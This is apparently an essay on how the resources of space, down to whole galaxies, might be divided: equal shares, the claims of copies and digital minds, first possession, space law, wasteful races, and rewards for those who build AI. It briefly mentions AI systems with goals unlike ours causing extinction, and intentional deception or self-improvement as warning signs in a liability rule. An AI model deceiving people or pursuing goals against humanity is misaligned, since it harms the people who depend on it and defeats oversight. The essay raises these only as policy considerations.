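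The dividend can include newcomers because the state divides the yearly earnings and keeps the fund. It is also safe from Ada for now, because a few thousand dollars a year doesn't cover the cost of raising a child, and a migrant has to live in the state for a whole year before collecting. But if a trillion digital residents could qualify, the budget that paid about 600,000 people $1,000 each would pay them less than a tenth of a cent each. Even without copies, the model would work only for stars near enough for income to be sent back.

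### Providing for people born later

Setting the date in the past is the simplest protection against copying, because nobody can go back and add themselves to the list. But the longer the gap between that date and the division, the more people are left out. A gap of ten years would exclude about 1.3 billion people, including every child under ten. People also have to believe the date won't change, since Ada might still make a trillion copies if she expected them to force a recount. Any list will also miss some people who should be on it. In 2025 Bristol Bay was still offering 100 shares to people who had qualified in 1971 but never enrolled.

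Another protection is to count a person and all their copies as one holder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, in which someone who makes duplicates might have to share their vote with them. Ada's group would then keep one share however large it grew. Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person rather than a new one. That is plausible just after the copy is made, but after a thousand years of separate lives, two copies might have little in common, and either could object to splitting a share with a trillion others she never chose to create. Ada could also avoid the rule by building new minds that share her goals but not her memories.

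Requiring creators to endow each new mind with resources would cover those cases too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think societies would restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If a restriction would be fair to humans who could reproduce that fast, it may also be fair to digital minds that can.

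The size of the endowment determines how many minds a person can create. If each new mind must get a full equal share, someone who holds one share can't create anyone without giving up everything. If one star is enough, someone with 49 billion stars could create nearly 49 billion minds without taking anything from anyone else. The rule would also make parenthood depend on wealth, since a person who had lost their share couldn't provide the endowment required to have a child.

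A reserve for the later-born would help with that. Suppose the founders set aside half of the 20 billion galaxies and gave each newborn 1.2 galaxies, the same share as each person on the first list. At today's rate of 130 million births a year, the reserve would run out in 63 years. If each newborn got a single star instead, 1% of the galaxies would last about 150 billion years at that birth rate, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. A child who stayed on Earth would need one of the nearer stars, though. Releasing resources in stages would make it easier to correct the amount.

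Copying one mind would use up even the generous reserve of single stars after about 64 doublings. The reserve would therefore need a quota, which Shulman and Bostrom mention as an alternative to bonds. Human parents and digital minds could draw on it up to the same limit, and anyone who wanted more offspring would have to endow the extra ones from their own holdings. Shares that return at death, like the new Alaska Native stock, could refill the reserve, but little would come back if advanced medicine let the first holders live for a million years.

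### AI systems and uploaded minds

An uploaded person has a strong claim to keep their share. If Omar, one of the bidders in the auction, moved from a dying body to a computer, taking his galaxy away would punish him for staying alive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain would be conscious, and that it could count as the person's survival. They don't fully endorse the paper's list of claims.

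The case for including new AI systems starts from two principles in both of their papers. Beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An AI that matched a human in these respects would have an equally good claim to the resources of space. Its date of creation wouldn't be a good reason to exclude it unless a human baby could be excluded for the same reason.

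Shulman and Bostrom add that many digital minds could live well on very little. They ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. This supports very different shares depending on the goal. Someone who wants the most total welfare would give the digital minds nearly everything, while someone who wants each individual to do equally well, as Otsuka does, would give each digital mind less than a human because it needs less. One of the papers' examples is a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars and would be perfectly satisfied without owning any of them.

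*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many might have more weight together. Under an equal division, numbers alone would be enough, so a trillion AIs would get 99% of the galaxies even if each mattered exactly as much as a human.

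The best reason not to count AI systems automatically is that someone chooses what they want. A company could build a billion minds that all favour its own plans for the galaxies, and under a head count it would gain from every one. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would allow the law to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even those with the same moral status as other minds, to remove the incentive to make them.

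It is also very uncertain which AI systems have claims at all. Bostrom and Shulman say that it isn't obvious whether present systems are conscious to any degree, and that people disagree about how to tell. If systems that can't benefit from anything receive galaxies, the galaxies go to waste or serve whoever controls the systems. If conscious ones receive nothing, a vast population may live in poverty. *Digital Minds*, a forum post on research priorities, warns that the number of conscious AI systems could explode if companies have a reason to build them, but adds that it is unclear whether consciousness will have any commercial value.

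Some people would favour humans. States already spend more on their own citizens than on needier foreigners, and Shulman and Bostrom consider whether a species might do the same. They warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans would resemble racial supremacy. An appeal to social ties wouldn't exclude all AIs, since an AI that works with someone every day may be closer to that person than a stranger on another continent is.

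A different criticism is that nobody knows how to count these minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic, as though they were adapting human rights to beings that the concepts behind those rights don't fit. A head count is especially open to this objection because it assumes that minds are separate individuals, whereas software might pause for a century, run in a thousand places or merge with another program. Giving each new mind an endowment has the same problem. A fixed share for a whole group of related systems avoids it, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related AI instances may have some rights collectively.

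Because there is so much to divide, humans could keep a tiny fraction and still do very well. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds that benefit most from it, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They think the last option could be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything. By Ord's count, 0.01% would be two million galaxies, or about 24 million stars for each living person.

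Bostrom and Shulman's later list gives several possible minimums for humanity, with weaker arguments for the more generous ones. Everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. Each person might also get a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, and the humans alive at the time might together control around 10%. Bostrom and Shulman also think it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's share, because the dead might benefit from having their wishes carried out.

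A quadrillionth of the total would be about two million stars, and guaranteeing that much to each of the 8.2 billion people alive would use less than 0.001% of the total. But there are only a quadrillion such shares, so if copies counted as people, the guarantee would fail once each living person had made about 122,000 copies. Even a guarantee this small therefore needs either a fixed list of recipients or a limit on new claims.

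## First possession and its limits

Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes or works it, and nobody else has to agree. Unlike every version of equal shares, this rule doesn't need anyone to keep a list of holders. If people never settled on a rule, they would probably acquire galaxies this way anyway, so its faults matter even to those who would never choose it.

### Locke's argument

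The best-known defence comes from the English philosopher John Locke. Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), assumes that God gave the world to humanity in common, and asks how one person could come to own part of it without everyone's consent. He reasons as follows:

1. Each person owns their own body, and therefore their labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes that labour with it. The thing now contains something of theirs, which excludes other people's claims.
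3. This holds at least where the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
4. Nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils.

Locke's example is a man who gathers acorns under an oak. If the man had needed everyone's consent first, he would have starved. Taking harms nobody when the taker leaves enough for others, just as drinking from a river harms nobody when the whole river is left. His ban on spoilage keeps holdings small. If the grass rots on fenced land, the land counts as waste and anyone else may take it. He also thinks farming helps people who own no land, because someone who lives off ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones leaves the other ninety to everyone else.

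Self-copying machines could make it hard to meet Locke's condition that whoever takes something must leave enough for others. Someone who takes one star out of 10²¹ leaves plenty, but a single launch programme using such machines could take every galaxy within reach. Locke was confident that enough would be left partly because no one person's labour could subdue everything, and these machines remove that limit. Once the stock runs out, the condition may also make every earlier taking wrong. Whoever takes the last galaxy leaves nothing for the next person, so that taking is wrong. The taker before them left only a galaxy that nobody could rightfully take, so that taking was wrong too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

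The ban on spoilage also creates a problem for owners who leave resources unused. Stars radiate energy into empty space whether or not anyone owns them. If waste cancels a title, a holder who keeps a galaxy wild, or saves its fuel until the universe is colder, could lose it to someone who would burn the fuel at once. Locke's treatment of America is an ugly precedent. He described much of it as vacant or waste and compared it with the farms of Devonshire, although people already lived there and used the land in other ways.

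### Nozick's weaker condition

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, weakens the condition, known as the Lockean proviso, so that it doesn't condemn every taker. In his version, taking something is wrong only if it makes other people worse off because they can no longer use it. Losing the chance to take something similar doesn't count. A taker who does make others worse off may still go ahead after compensating them.

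Nozick compares people's situation with life without private ownership. That standard is low, so he expects the proviso to matter only in emergencies. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other water holes dried up later. For galaxies, which nobody uses now, the proviso would require almost nothing, so Otsuka's objection to it applies in full.

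Nozick's remarks on discovery set a stricter limit. Suppose someone finds a substance in a remote place, learns that it cures a disease and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's right, perhaps by restricting who can inherit it. He would limit patents in the same way, to roughly the time others would have needed to make the invention independently. If the same reasoning applies to a galaxy, and a second expedition would have landed ten years after the first, then arriving first justifies only about ten years of exclusive use, plus a right to whatever the settlers have built.

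### How much a probe can claim

Even if labour creates ownership, it isn't clear how far the ownership extends. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would come to own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. Locke's rule would give the astronaut only the plot, since it limits farmers to land that they work and whose product they can use. By the same rule, a 30-gram machine that lands on one asteroid would gain only that asteroid, for itself or its owner. But the machine could go on to work the whole galaxy within a tiny fraction of the time its journey took.

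Whether the work belongs to the machine's owner depends on what the machine is. Locke counts the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut as his own. A probe with no interests is like the horse, so its work would count as its owner's. If the AI on board is a person in the moral sense, it owns its labour by Locke's first step, and the sender needs an agreement with it, as a master has with a servant. If the AI never had the chance to refuse, it would have a better claim to the galaxy than the sender.

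The timing of possession matters as well. Locke says that a hare already belongs to the person who is hunting it. By analogy, someone could own a galaxy from the day they launch a probe at it, billions of years before the probe arrives. A New York court took the opposite view in *Pierson v. Post* (1805), when it gave a fox to the man who caught it and not to the one whose hounds had been chasing it. Each possible test would start a different race:

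| A galaxy belongs to whoever first | What rivals would hurry to do |
|---|---|
| observes it | publish catalogues of galaxies |
| launches a probe at it | launch early, even if the probe is slow |
| lands there | build the fastest probe |
| puts its stars to use | arrive fast and build fast |

Granting ownership to whoever launches first is the least wasteful of the possession tests that require a journey, because nobody has to fly fast to win. But it also lets someone claim everything within hours by launching cheap probes that may never arrive.

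### Discovery without an allocator

The modern case for possession depends less on labour. In *Property Rights in Space*, the economist David Friedman asks when it is worth treating something as property. Ownership gives people a reason to produce and maintain things, and it tends to move those things to whoever values them most, but someone has to enforce it, and people waste effort competing for things that already exist. Nobody needs an incentive to make asteroids, but finding out what one contains is expensive and useful, so Friedman suggests that it might make sense to give an asteroid to whoever lands on it, much as mining law gives miners their claims.

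Friedman also explains how such claims could survive without a government. A mining settlement can dig in behind rock and throw some of it at intruders, while a ship trying to land is exposed. Owners can also commit themselves to fighting for more than a thing is worth. In his example, Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands at a cost greater than their value, which discouraged Spain from trying to take Gibraltar. Such commitments work only if everyone recognizes roughly the same set of claims. It is much easier to check who landed first than to check a calculation of equal value across billions of galaxies.

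The argument from discovery is better for asteroids than for galaxies. People can already survey distant galaxies by telescope without owning them, and a prize or a fee could pay for closer inspection. The argument from enforcement remains strong. If defence is easier than attack in space, settlers could hold what they reach, and enforcing any other rule would require dislodging them or binding them to it before they left.

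### Lowe's rented plots

Possession can be temporary. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe proposes that people and groups compete for temporary, conditional rights to plots on the Moon. In a passage quoted in *How to allocate space rights?*, she says holders would keep all the profit from permitted uses but pay rent at a rate set by supply and demand. They would get part of the rent back for meeting conditions based on Locke's. Helping to reduce poverty would count towards leaving "enough, and as good", and conservation would count towards avoiding spoilage. The rent would go into a fund that invests in space innovation, so more people could afford to compete.

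Her plan departs from pure first come, first served by first dividing the Moon's surface among nations, which then rent, sell or give lots to their citizens, according to The Hill's *Is it time to sell the moon?* Financial Times' *Lunar property rights* adds that holders couldn't pass plots down through their families. Tribune (2022) still calls the plan, in essence, privatization of the Moon.

Charging rent removes much of the reason to race for land. If the rent equals what the bare land is worth, someone who arrives early gains only from what they do with the land. Steiner's fund would have the same effect, but it would pay everyone equally, while Lowe's would pay for more activity in space.

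Both schemes work only where holders can still send income back. They couldn't do so from most of the reachable galaxies, so they would have to pay for those in advance, which turns the lease into a sale.

### What the law allows

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, no nation may appropriate outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The ban has no outer limit, so it covers galaxies as well as the Moon. But it mentions only national appropriation, and some lawyers have argued that it does not apply to private owners. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Privatize space to boost discovery and alleviate poverty*, the announcement of Lowe's plan, the treaty in effect rules out individual appropriation too. That is the more natural reading, because a title to land needs a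 state to recognize and enforce it, and the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

The harder dispute is over who owns resources after someone removes them. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain from an asteroid or other celestial body, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. The Act also disclaims any American sovereignty over the bodies. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics answer that the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation by use, and that a state that grants title to ore is exercising authority over the place it came from.

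The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. It makes the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system the common heritage of mankind, forbids anyone to own them while they are still in place, and calls for an international regime, much like the one for the deep seabed, to manage mining once that becomes feasible. It doesn't apply to other stars. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

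More countries have accepted the American view through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space that the United States and seven other countries established in 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation. Vietnam recently became the 78th country to sign, NASA announced. In September, NASA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories had joined. But the Accords aren't legally binding, and according to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026), they apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security.

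Locke drew almost the same line between taking and enclosing. English commons were land that people had agreed to keep open. He thought a commoner could dig ore there without asking, but couldn't fence off any of the land without the consent of everyone who shared it, because what remained wouldn't be as good for the others as the whole had been. The distinction makes sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice but fails for a project that takes all of Mercury apart to make solar collectors, because extracting the whole planet leaves the others with less than fencing it would. A swarm of collectors around the Sun could even capture all its light without removing any of its material.

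Present law therefore settles little about the most important uses of space resources. It is unclear which private uses would breach the Outer Space Treaty, according to *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. A state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

### The cost of a race

A race to claim a resource can destroy much of its value. When the United States gave western land to whoever settled it, families had a reason to move there before the land was worth farming, because waiting meant losing it. Friedman cites an argument that premature settlement used up a large part of the land's value.

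The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies similar reasoning to the stars. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch probes towards new stars. Nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, while empty stars are still plentiful, is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \cdot A},$$

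where *R* is the resources available for probes, *C* is the cost of each probe and *A* is the number that must set out for one to arrive safely. Suppose patient colonies build for 100 years and each founds ten new ones, while hasty colonies build for 50 years and each founds two. If each flight takes a century, the hasty line is 1,000 years ahead after twenty flights, and it takes the empty stars first. An even hastier line could overtake it. This continues until *G* falls to 1 at the front, where each colony spends whatever it can on probes and founds only one successor.

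Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks, because resources that can't support rapid growth would mostly survive. He wrote the paper partly to explain why people see no aliens, and its conclusions depend on colonists having varied aims, little coordination and enough time for selection to work. Hanson (2008) later stressed that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that his model involves many short journeys. If probes fly straight from the solar system to distant galaxies, selection has few generations in which to favor the hastiest colonists, although competition might still change how people use the resources.

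A standard model of contests, usually credited to the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how waste can arise without any selection over generations. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses how much to spend, and the chance of winning equals that rival's part of the total spending. If rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ, its expected gain is

$$\frac{x_i}{x_1+\dots+x_n}V - x_i.$$

Each rival raises its spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize. When all of them do this, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. With 20 billion galaxies as the prize, and costs measured in galaxies:

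| Rivals | Part of the prize spent | Expected gain for each | Gain for each if they share equally without racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| 3 | 67% | 2.2 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 10 | 90% | 200 million | 2 billion |
| 100 | 99% | 2 million | 200 million |

The model assumes that the rivals are equally able, value the prize equally, don't mind risk and choose their spending once, at the same time. It also assumes that the spending produces nothing useful and that the rivals have enough resources for it. The amount wasted depends heavily on these assumptions. If there are two rivals and one has to spend ten times as much for the same effect, together they waste only about 17% of the prize instead of 50%, and the stronger rival wins 91% of the time.

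The assumption that rivals have enough to spend fails most clearly in space. Before the first launch, they have at most the resources of one solar system, a tiny fraction of those in 20 billion galaxies, so they can't spend 90% of the prize's value on the launch. The model then implies that each would spend everything it has, because even a slightly better chance of winning is worth more than all of its resources at home. A race between rivals who mainly want galaxies would be bad for people who mainly want a good life near Earth, and the rivals may also skimp on AI safety.

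A race to claim galaxies could also waste energy on faster probes. A probe flying at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times the energy of one flying at 99%. If we ignore the expansion of space, it reaches a galaxy 4 billion light years away about 36 million years sooner. Humanity as a whole gains little from this, since it shortens the journey by less than 1%, but it could decide which rival gets the galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a free-for-all could consume much of the possible value in the worst case, but says it is unclear whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up probes or launch more of them.

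The same essay proposes sending a superintelligent AI with every probe to enforce a short list of rules, including limits on wasteful racing. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only those rules. A simpler remedy is to decide who gets which galaxies before anyone launches, so that no one gains by arriving first. Both remedies require people to agree on rules first, so first possession loses the advantage of not needing anyone to allocate resources.

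### A temporary lead made permanent

An early start hardly helps over billions of light years. A probe that leaves a year late can still arrive first by flying about one part in four billion faster. A head start matters far more over short distances. If a probe flies to a star ten light years away at 90% of the speed of light, a rival that leaves a year later must fly at about 99% to arrive at the same time.

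A lead in AI could matter most in the solar system. Forethought argues that a country or company briefly ahead could use its lead to take unowned resources there and so become permanently richer than everyone else. The Sun gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Whoever captured most of it could outgrow and dominate the others without attacking them, and would have much more power in any negotiation over the galaxies.

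A small calculation shows how a short lead could become a lasting one. Suppose two rivals build solar collectors at the same rate of growth, but one starts *a* years earlier, and each doubles its collectors every *d* years. When they have used up all the room around the Sun, the leader holds

$$\frac{2^{a/d}}{1+2^{a/d}}$$

of the total. With a lead of one year and a doubling time of one year, that is two thirds. If the collectors double every month, it is 99.98%. The follower may have equally good technology a year later, but it can no longer catch up, because there is no unclaimed sunlight left. Fast growth makes first possession much more unequal, and fast growth is what people expect from advanced AI.

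The follower could object, or threaten war before the leader finishes. Forethought would prefer that states agree on limits beforehand, and suggests the limits could be temporary. They might begin only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, so they would not affect today's small projects. A new law or treaty could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Forethought thinks such a clause might pass without much resistance now, while hardly anyone expects to use it.

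## Reward for helping to build AI

First possession gives a galaxy to whoever reaches it first. Another rule gives a larger share of space to the people who made galaxies reachable by building the AI that designs and runs the probes. One argument for this rule is that builders deserve a larger share for their contribution. The other is that promising them one leads people to build AI sooner or better.

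Arguments from desert and from incentives can support very different rewards for the same person. Suppose an engineer has an idea that makes a thousand more galaxies reachable, and she would have done the work for an ordinary salary. Someone who cares about desert might give her hundreds of galaxies, while someone who cares only about incentives would give her the salary.

### What an incentive has to pay

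Whether to divide the value or pay people to take part is already a practical question for anyone whose work AI uses. Many proposals for paying artists and copyright owners divide money that has already come in. *Compensation Design* (2026) instead models how to get people to take part voluntarily when the budget is fixed and only they know what taking part costs them.

Suppose two writers could each add $10 to the value of an AI product. One would license her work for as little as $1, and the other for as little as $6. Paying them the value they add would cost $20. A buyer who knew these minimums could pay $7 in total, but one who wants both writers and can't tell them apart has to offer each $6, which gives the first writer $5 more than she needed. Incentives can therefore justify paying some people more than they need, but only as much as it takes to get the work done.

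AI companies already hire researchers and raise money without promising anyone a share of space, so no extra share may be needed to get people to help build AI. If one is needed, it could still be tiny. Giving one additional star to each of 100,000 builders would use one part in 2.5 million of the Milky Way's stars.

A larger prize can also lead people to build AI less safely. Suppose a lab that works carefully has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its AI would then be safe 95% of the time. If it hurries, it has a 60% chance of finishing first, but its AI would be safe only 80% of the time. Even if the prize is awarded only for safe AI, hurrying raises the lab's chance of winning it from 38% to 48%. It also raises the chance that the lab causes a disaster from 2% to 12%. Leaving aside what rivals might do, the lab will hurry if it wants the prize more than it fears the disaster, and a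 larger prize makes that more likely.

A survey by Daniel Kokotajlo gives some weak evidence on how labs might behave. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. He asked about a hundred people, roughly 40% from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead. These were guesses about other people's behaviour, but a prize for finishing first would give companies more to lose from each month of caution.

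Rewarding every lab that passes strict safety inspections would be safer than rewarding only the first to finish. But the promise of a reward would change how labs build AI only if they believed it. *on owning galaxies* questions why the people accelerating AI expect to own galaxies at all, when nobody has a solid argument that property rights will survive.

This argument becomes much weaker after superintelligence. A commenter on *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post criticizing the ending of the AI 2040 scenario, says that people now defend inequality as a reward for hard work and talent or as something markets need, and that neither defence would hold by then. That seems right about future work, which machines would do anyway. But the comment too quickly dismisses the idea that people deserve a reward for past work, since someone who worked hard in 2026 will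 still have done so after machines take over.

### Who built it

Founders and staff have the most visible claim to have built AI, but they relied on many others. Investors paid for the data centres. Very few firms can supply the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives Nvidia and Huawei as examples of designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC as examples of manufacturers. Taxpayers funded much of the university research on neural networks, and earlier scientists worked out the mathematics and electronics. A huge number of people wrote the text that the models learned from.

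Many of these contributors have already received the payment they agreed to. A chip maker that sold a processor has no obvious claim to what the buyer makes with it, just as a toolmaker has no claim to the house a carpenter builds. Staff accepted salaries and stock. Scientists who published their results let everyone use them, which gives their heirs little basis for a larger share. If taxpayers paid for research so that everyone could benefit, that purpose also supports sharing the gains widely.

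The people who produced the training data are in a different position, because most of them never agreed to a price. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) propose treating data at least partly as labour. Companies usually treat it as capital that they create by observing willing users. The researchers argue that this overlooks users' part in making the data, gives them less reason to produce good data and distributes the gains unequally. Dominant companies benefit from getting data free, so the researchers look to competition, regulation and an organized movement of data workers to give users more bargaining power.

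Lanier and Weyl add that payment for data might provide income and meaning where many traditional occupations no longer exist. Their case is especially strong for AI that replaces the people it learned from. A translator whose published translations helped train a model may lose her job to it without having had a chance to negotiate. She can reasonably say that she helped build the model, even though she never worked for the company that made it.

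People wrote most of AI's training text for other reasons and would have written it anyway. The need for incentives therefore doesn't justify paying them for old work, though it could justify paying for new work. They may still deserve payment for the old work, just as a musician who plays in a park for pleasure has a fair claim to some of the money if someone secretly sells tickets.

But this claim doesn't lead to equal shares. A prolific writer in English would probably get far more than someone who writes little in a language with few speakers, and about two billion people don't use the internet. The claim also covers only part of what AI produces, and someone has to work out how large that part is.

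### Measuring a joint contribution

Economists often explain wages by marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if one contributor dropped out. This works fairly well for a factory with a thousand similar workers, but it fails when several contributors are indispensable.

Suppose advanced AI creates a surplus of 100 and needs a lab, a chip maker and the writers of the training data, who act as one group. If any one of the three drops out, there is no AI. Each therefore has a marginal product of 100, and together they can claim 300 when there is only 100 to divide.

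The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For contributor *i* out of *n*, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

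where *N* is the set of all contributors, *S* is a group without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is what that group could produce alone. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies the method to training data, lists four attractive properties. The shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors get the same, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together.

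In the example, three contributors can arrive in six orders. Nothing works until the last one arrives, so the last one gets credit for the full 100. Each comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets an average of 33.3.

If a second lab could do everything the first one does, there would be four contributors, who can arrive in 24 orders. A lab gets credit only if it arrives after the chips and the data but before the other lab, which happens in two of those orders. Each lab therefore gets 100 × 2/24, or 8.3. The chip maker and the authors split the rest equally, at 41.7 each.

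| Labs | Measure | Each lab | Chip maker | Data authors | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marginal product | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | Shapley value | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 2 | marginal product | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | Shapley value | 8.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 100 |
| 5 | marginal product | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | Shapley value | 1.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 100 |

The first lab's share falls by three quarters when a rival could take its place, even though it does the same work. If the leading AI companies are only about three months apart, each is close to replaceable, so its claim to have made the difference is weak. A sole supplier of chips would have a stronger claim.

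This calculation doesn't show that the chip maker deserves five times as much as a lab. Chip makers may be scarce because of patents, export controls or luck, and the calculation leaves out effort and sacrifice. It also leaves open whether people should receive galaxies in proportion to their contributions, since the people who made the AI didn't make the galaxies.

Using Shapley values to set shares would also affect how people behave beforehand. The two labs get 16.7 in total, but would get 33.3 if they merged. A lab that sabotaged its only rival would quadruple its share. Others could gain by splitting up. With one lab, the data authors get 33.3 as a single group, but if they formed two groups and the AI needed both, each would get 25, for a total of 50. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". The paper tests it by dividing Google's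 and Sprite's training data into subgroups without changing either brand's total. It proposes a method that values the individual items in each group, so that such splits matter less.

The authors' total also depends on how much of their writing the AI needs. Suppose there is one lab, and a vast number of authors arrive separately. If the AI needs only half of the authors, each one has a marginal product of zero because the AI could be built without them. In a random order, half the authors have arrived about halfway through. They complete the set only if the lab and the chips are already there, which happens a quarter of the time, so the authors share 25. If the AI needs 90% of them, they share 81. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

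The formula would be very hard to apply because it needs a value for every possible group, and 40 contributors can form about a trillion groups. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders instead. *AME* (2026), which divides credit among different kinds of contributor to generative AI, substitutes a default model when a group lacks the real base model. It also warns that weak contributors can get undeserved credit for what they would add to small groups, even if they add nothing once everyone else is included.

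Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, already uses estimated Shapley values to pay the sources its agents draw on, according to *Compensation Design*. Estimating what one source adds to a search is easier than estimating what Taiwan's chip factories, or everyone who wrote a web page, contributed to the development of AI.

### Earlier but riskier

The surplus in these examples is the difference between having AI and never having it. This comparison gives builders their best argument for a share of the stars themselves. A galaxy nobody can reach is worth nothing to anyone, so perhaps whoever makes it reachable creates all of its value.

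But if one group of builders had not built AI, another probably would have built it later. The first group's contribution is then mostly the time it saved, as with Nozick's discoverer of a cure. If the builders bring AI forward by ten years, only around 30 more of the 20 billion galaxies stay within reach. They may also bring forward medicine that saves millions of lives. Saving those lives would be a very good reason to make the builders rich on Earth, but it would hardly justify giving them a large part of the universe.

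Builders may even have made a negative contribution. If bringing AI forward by ten years saves 30 galaxies but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that loses everything, the expected loss from that risk is 20,000 galaxies. Counting only galaxies, the builders make a positive contribution only if the added risk is below about 1.5 in a billion. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI with goals unlike ours causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, Qubit reports. Other researchers give much lower figures, but if hurrying added even a tiny fraction of the 10% to 30% risk, the expected loss would outweigh the galaxies saved.

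A careful lab might have lowered the risk by getting ahead of a reckless one, in which case its contribution could be enormous and positive. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each believes his rivals would be worse, which can't be true for all of them.

Measuring AI builders' contributions afterward isn't enough to decide their reward, because resources will be divided only if AI hasn't destroyed everyone. Judging builders by the surplus they produced would ignore the risk they took, just as judging drunk drivers only by those who got home would ignore the crashes.

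Defenders of the builders can reply that the law allowed investors and staff to do this work, that many people admired it, and that other investors don't usually lose their returns because their companies imposed risks on the public. They can argue that taking the returns away later would be unfair to people who had relied on the existing rules. Anyone who thinks badly of what the builders did could praise them less without taking their property.

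This is a good defence of the money they have earned. It doesn't support a bonus in galaxies, because the accepted rules never promised one. The same rules also let governments change taxes and make companies pay for harm. Hanson has proposed strict liability for some AI harms, with damages of

$$D = (M + H)F^N,$$

where *H* is the harm to victims, *M* is a fixed extra amount and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs, such as self-improvement, intentional deception or negligent monitoring, contributed to the harm. If *H* is $1 billion, *M* is $100 million, *F* is 2 and three signs are present, the company owes $8.8 billion. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the rule would have to work through smaller disasters and compulsory insurance.

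### A tenth for altruists

Another approach is to reward people for behaving well during the transition, whether or not they helped to build AI. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the epilogue's plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. This could include people who slowed down a dangerous project, who would get nothing from a reward for building AI.

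Such a prize might recognize acts like Kokotajlo's own departure from OpenAI in 2024. He was prepared to lose about $2 million in equity to avoid a clause that would have barred him from criticizing the company. This was good evidence of his sincerity because nobody was offering him a share of space in return.

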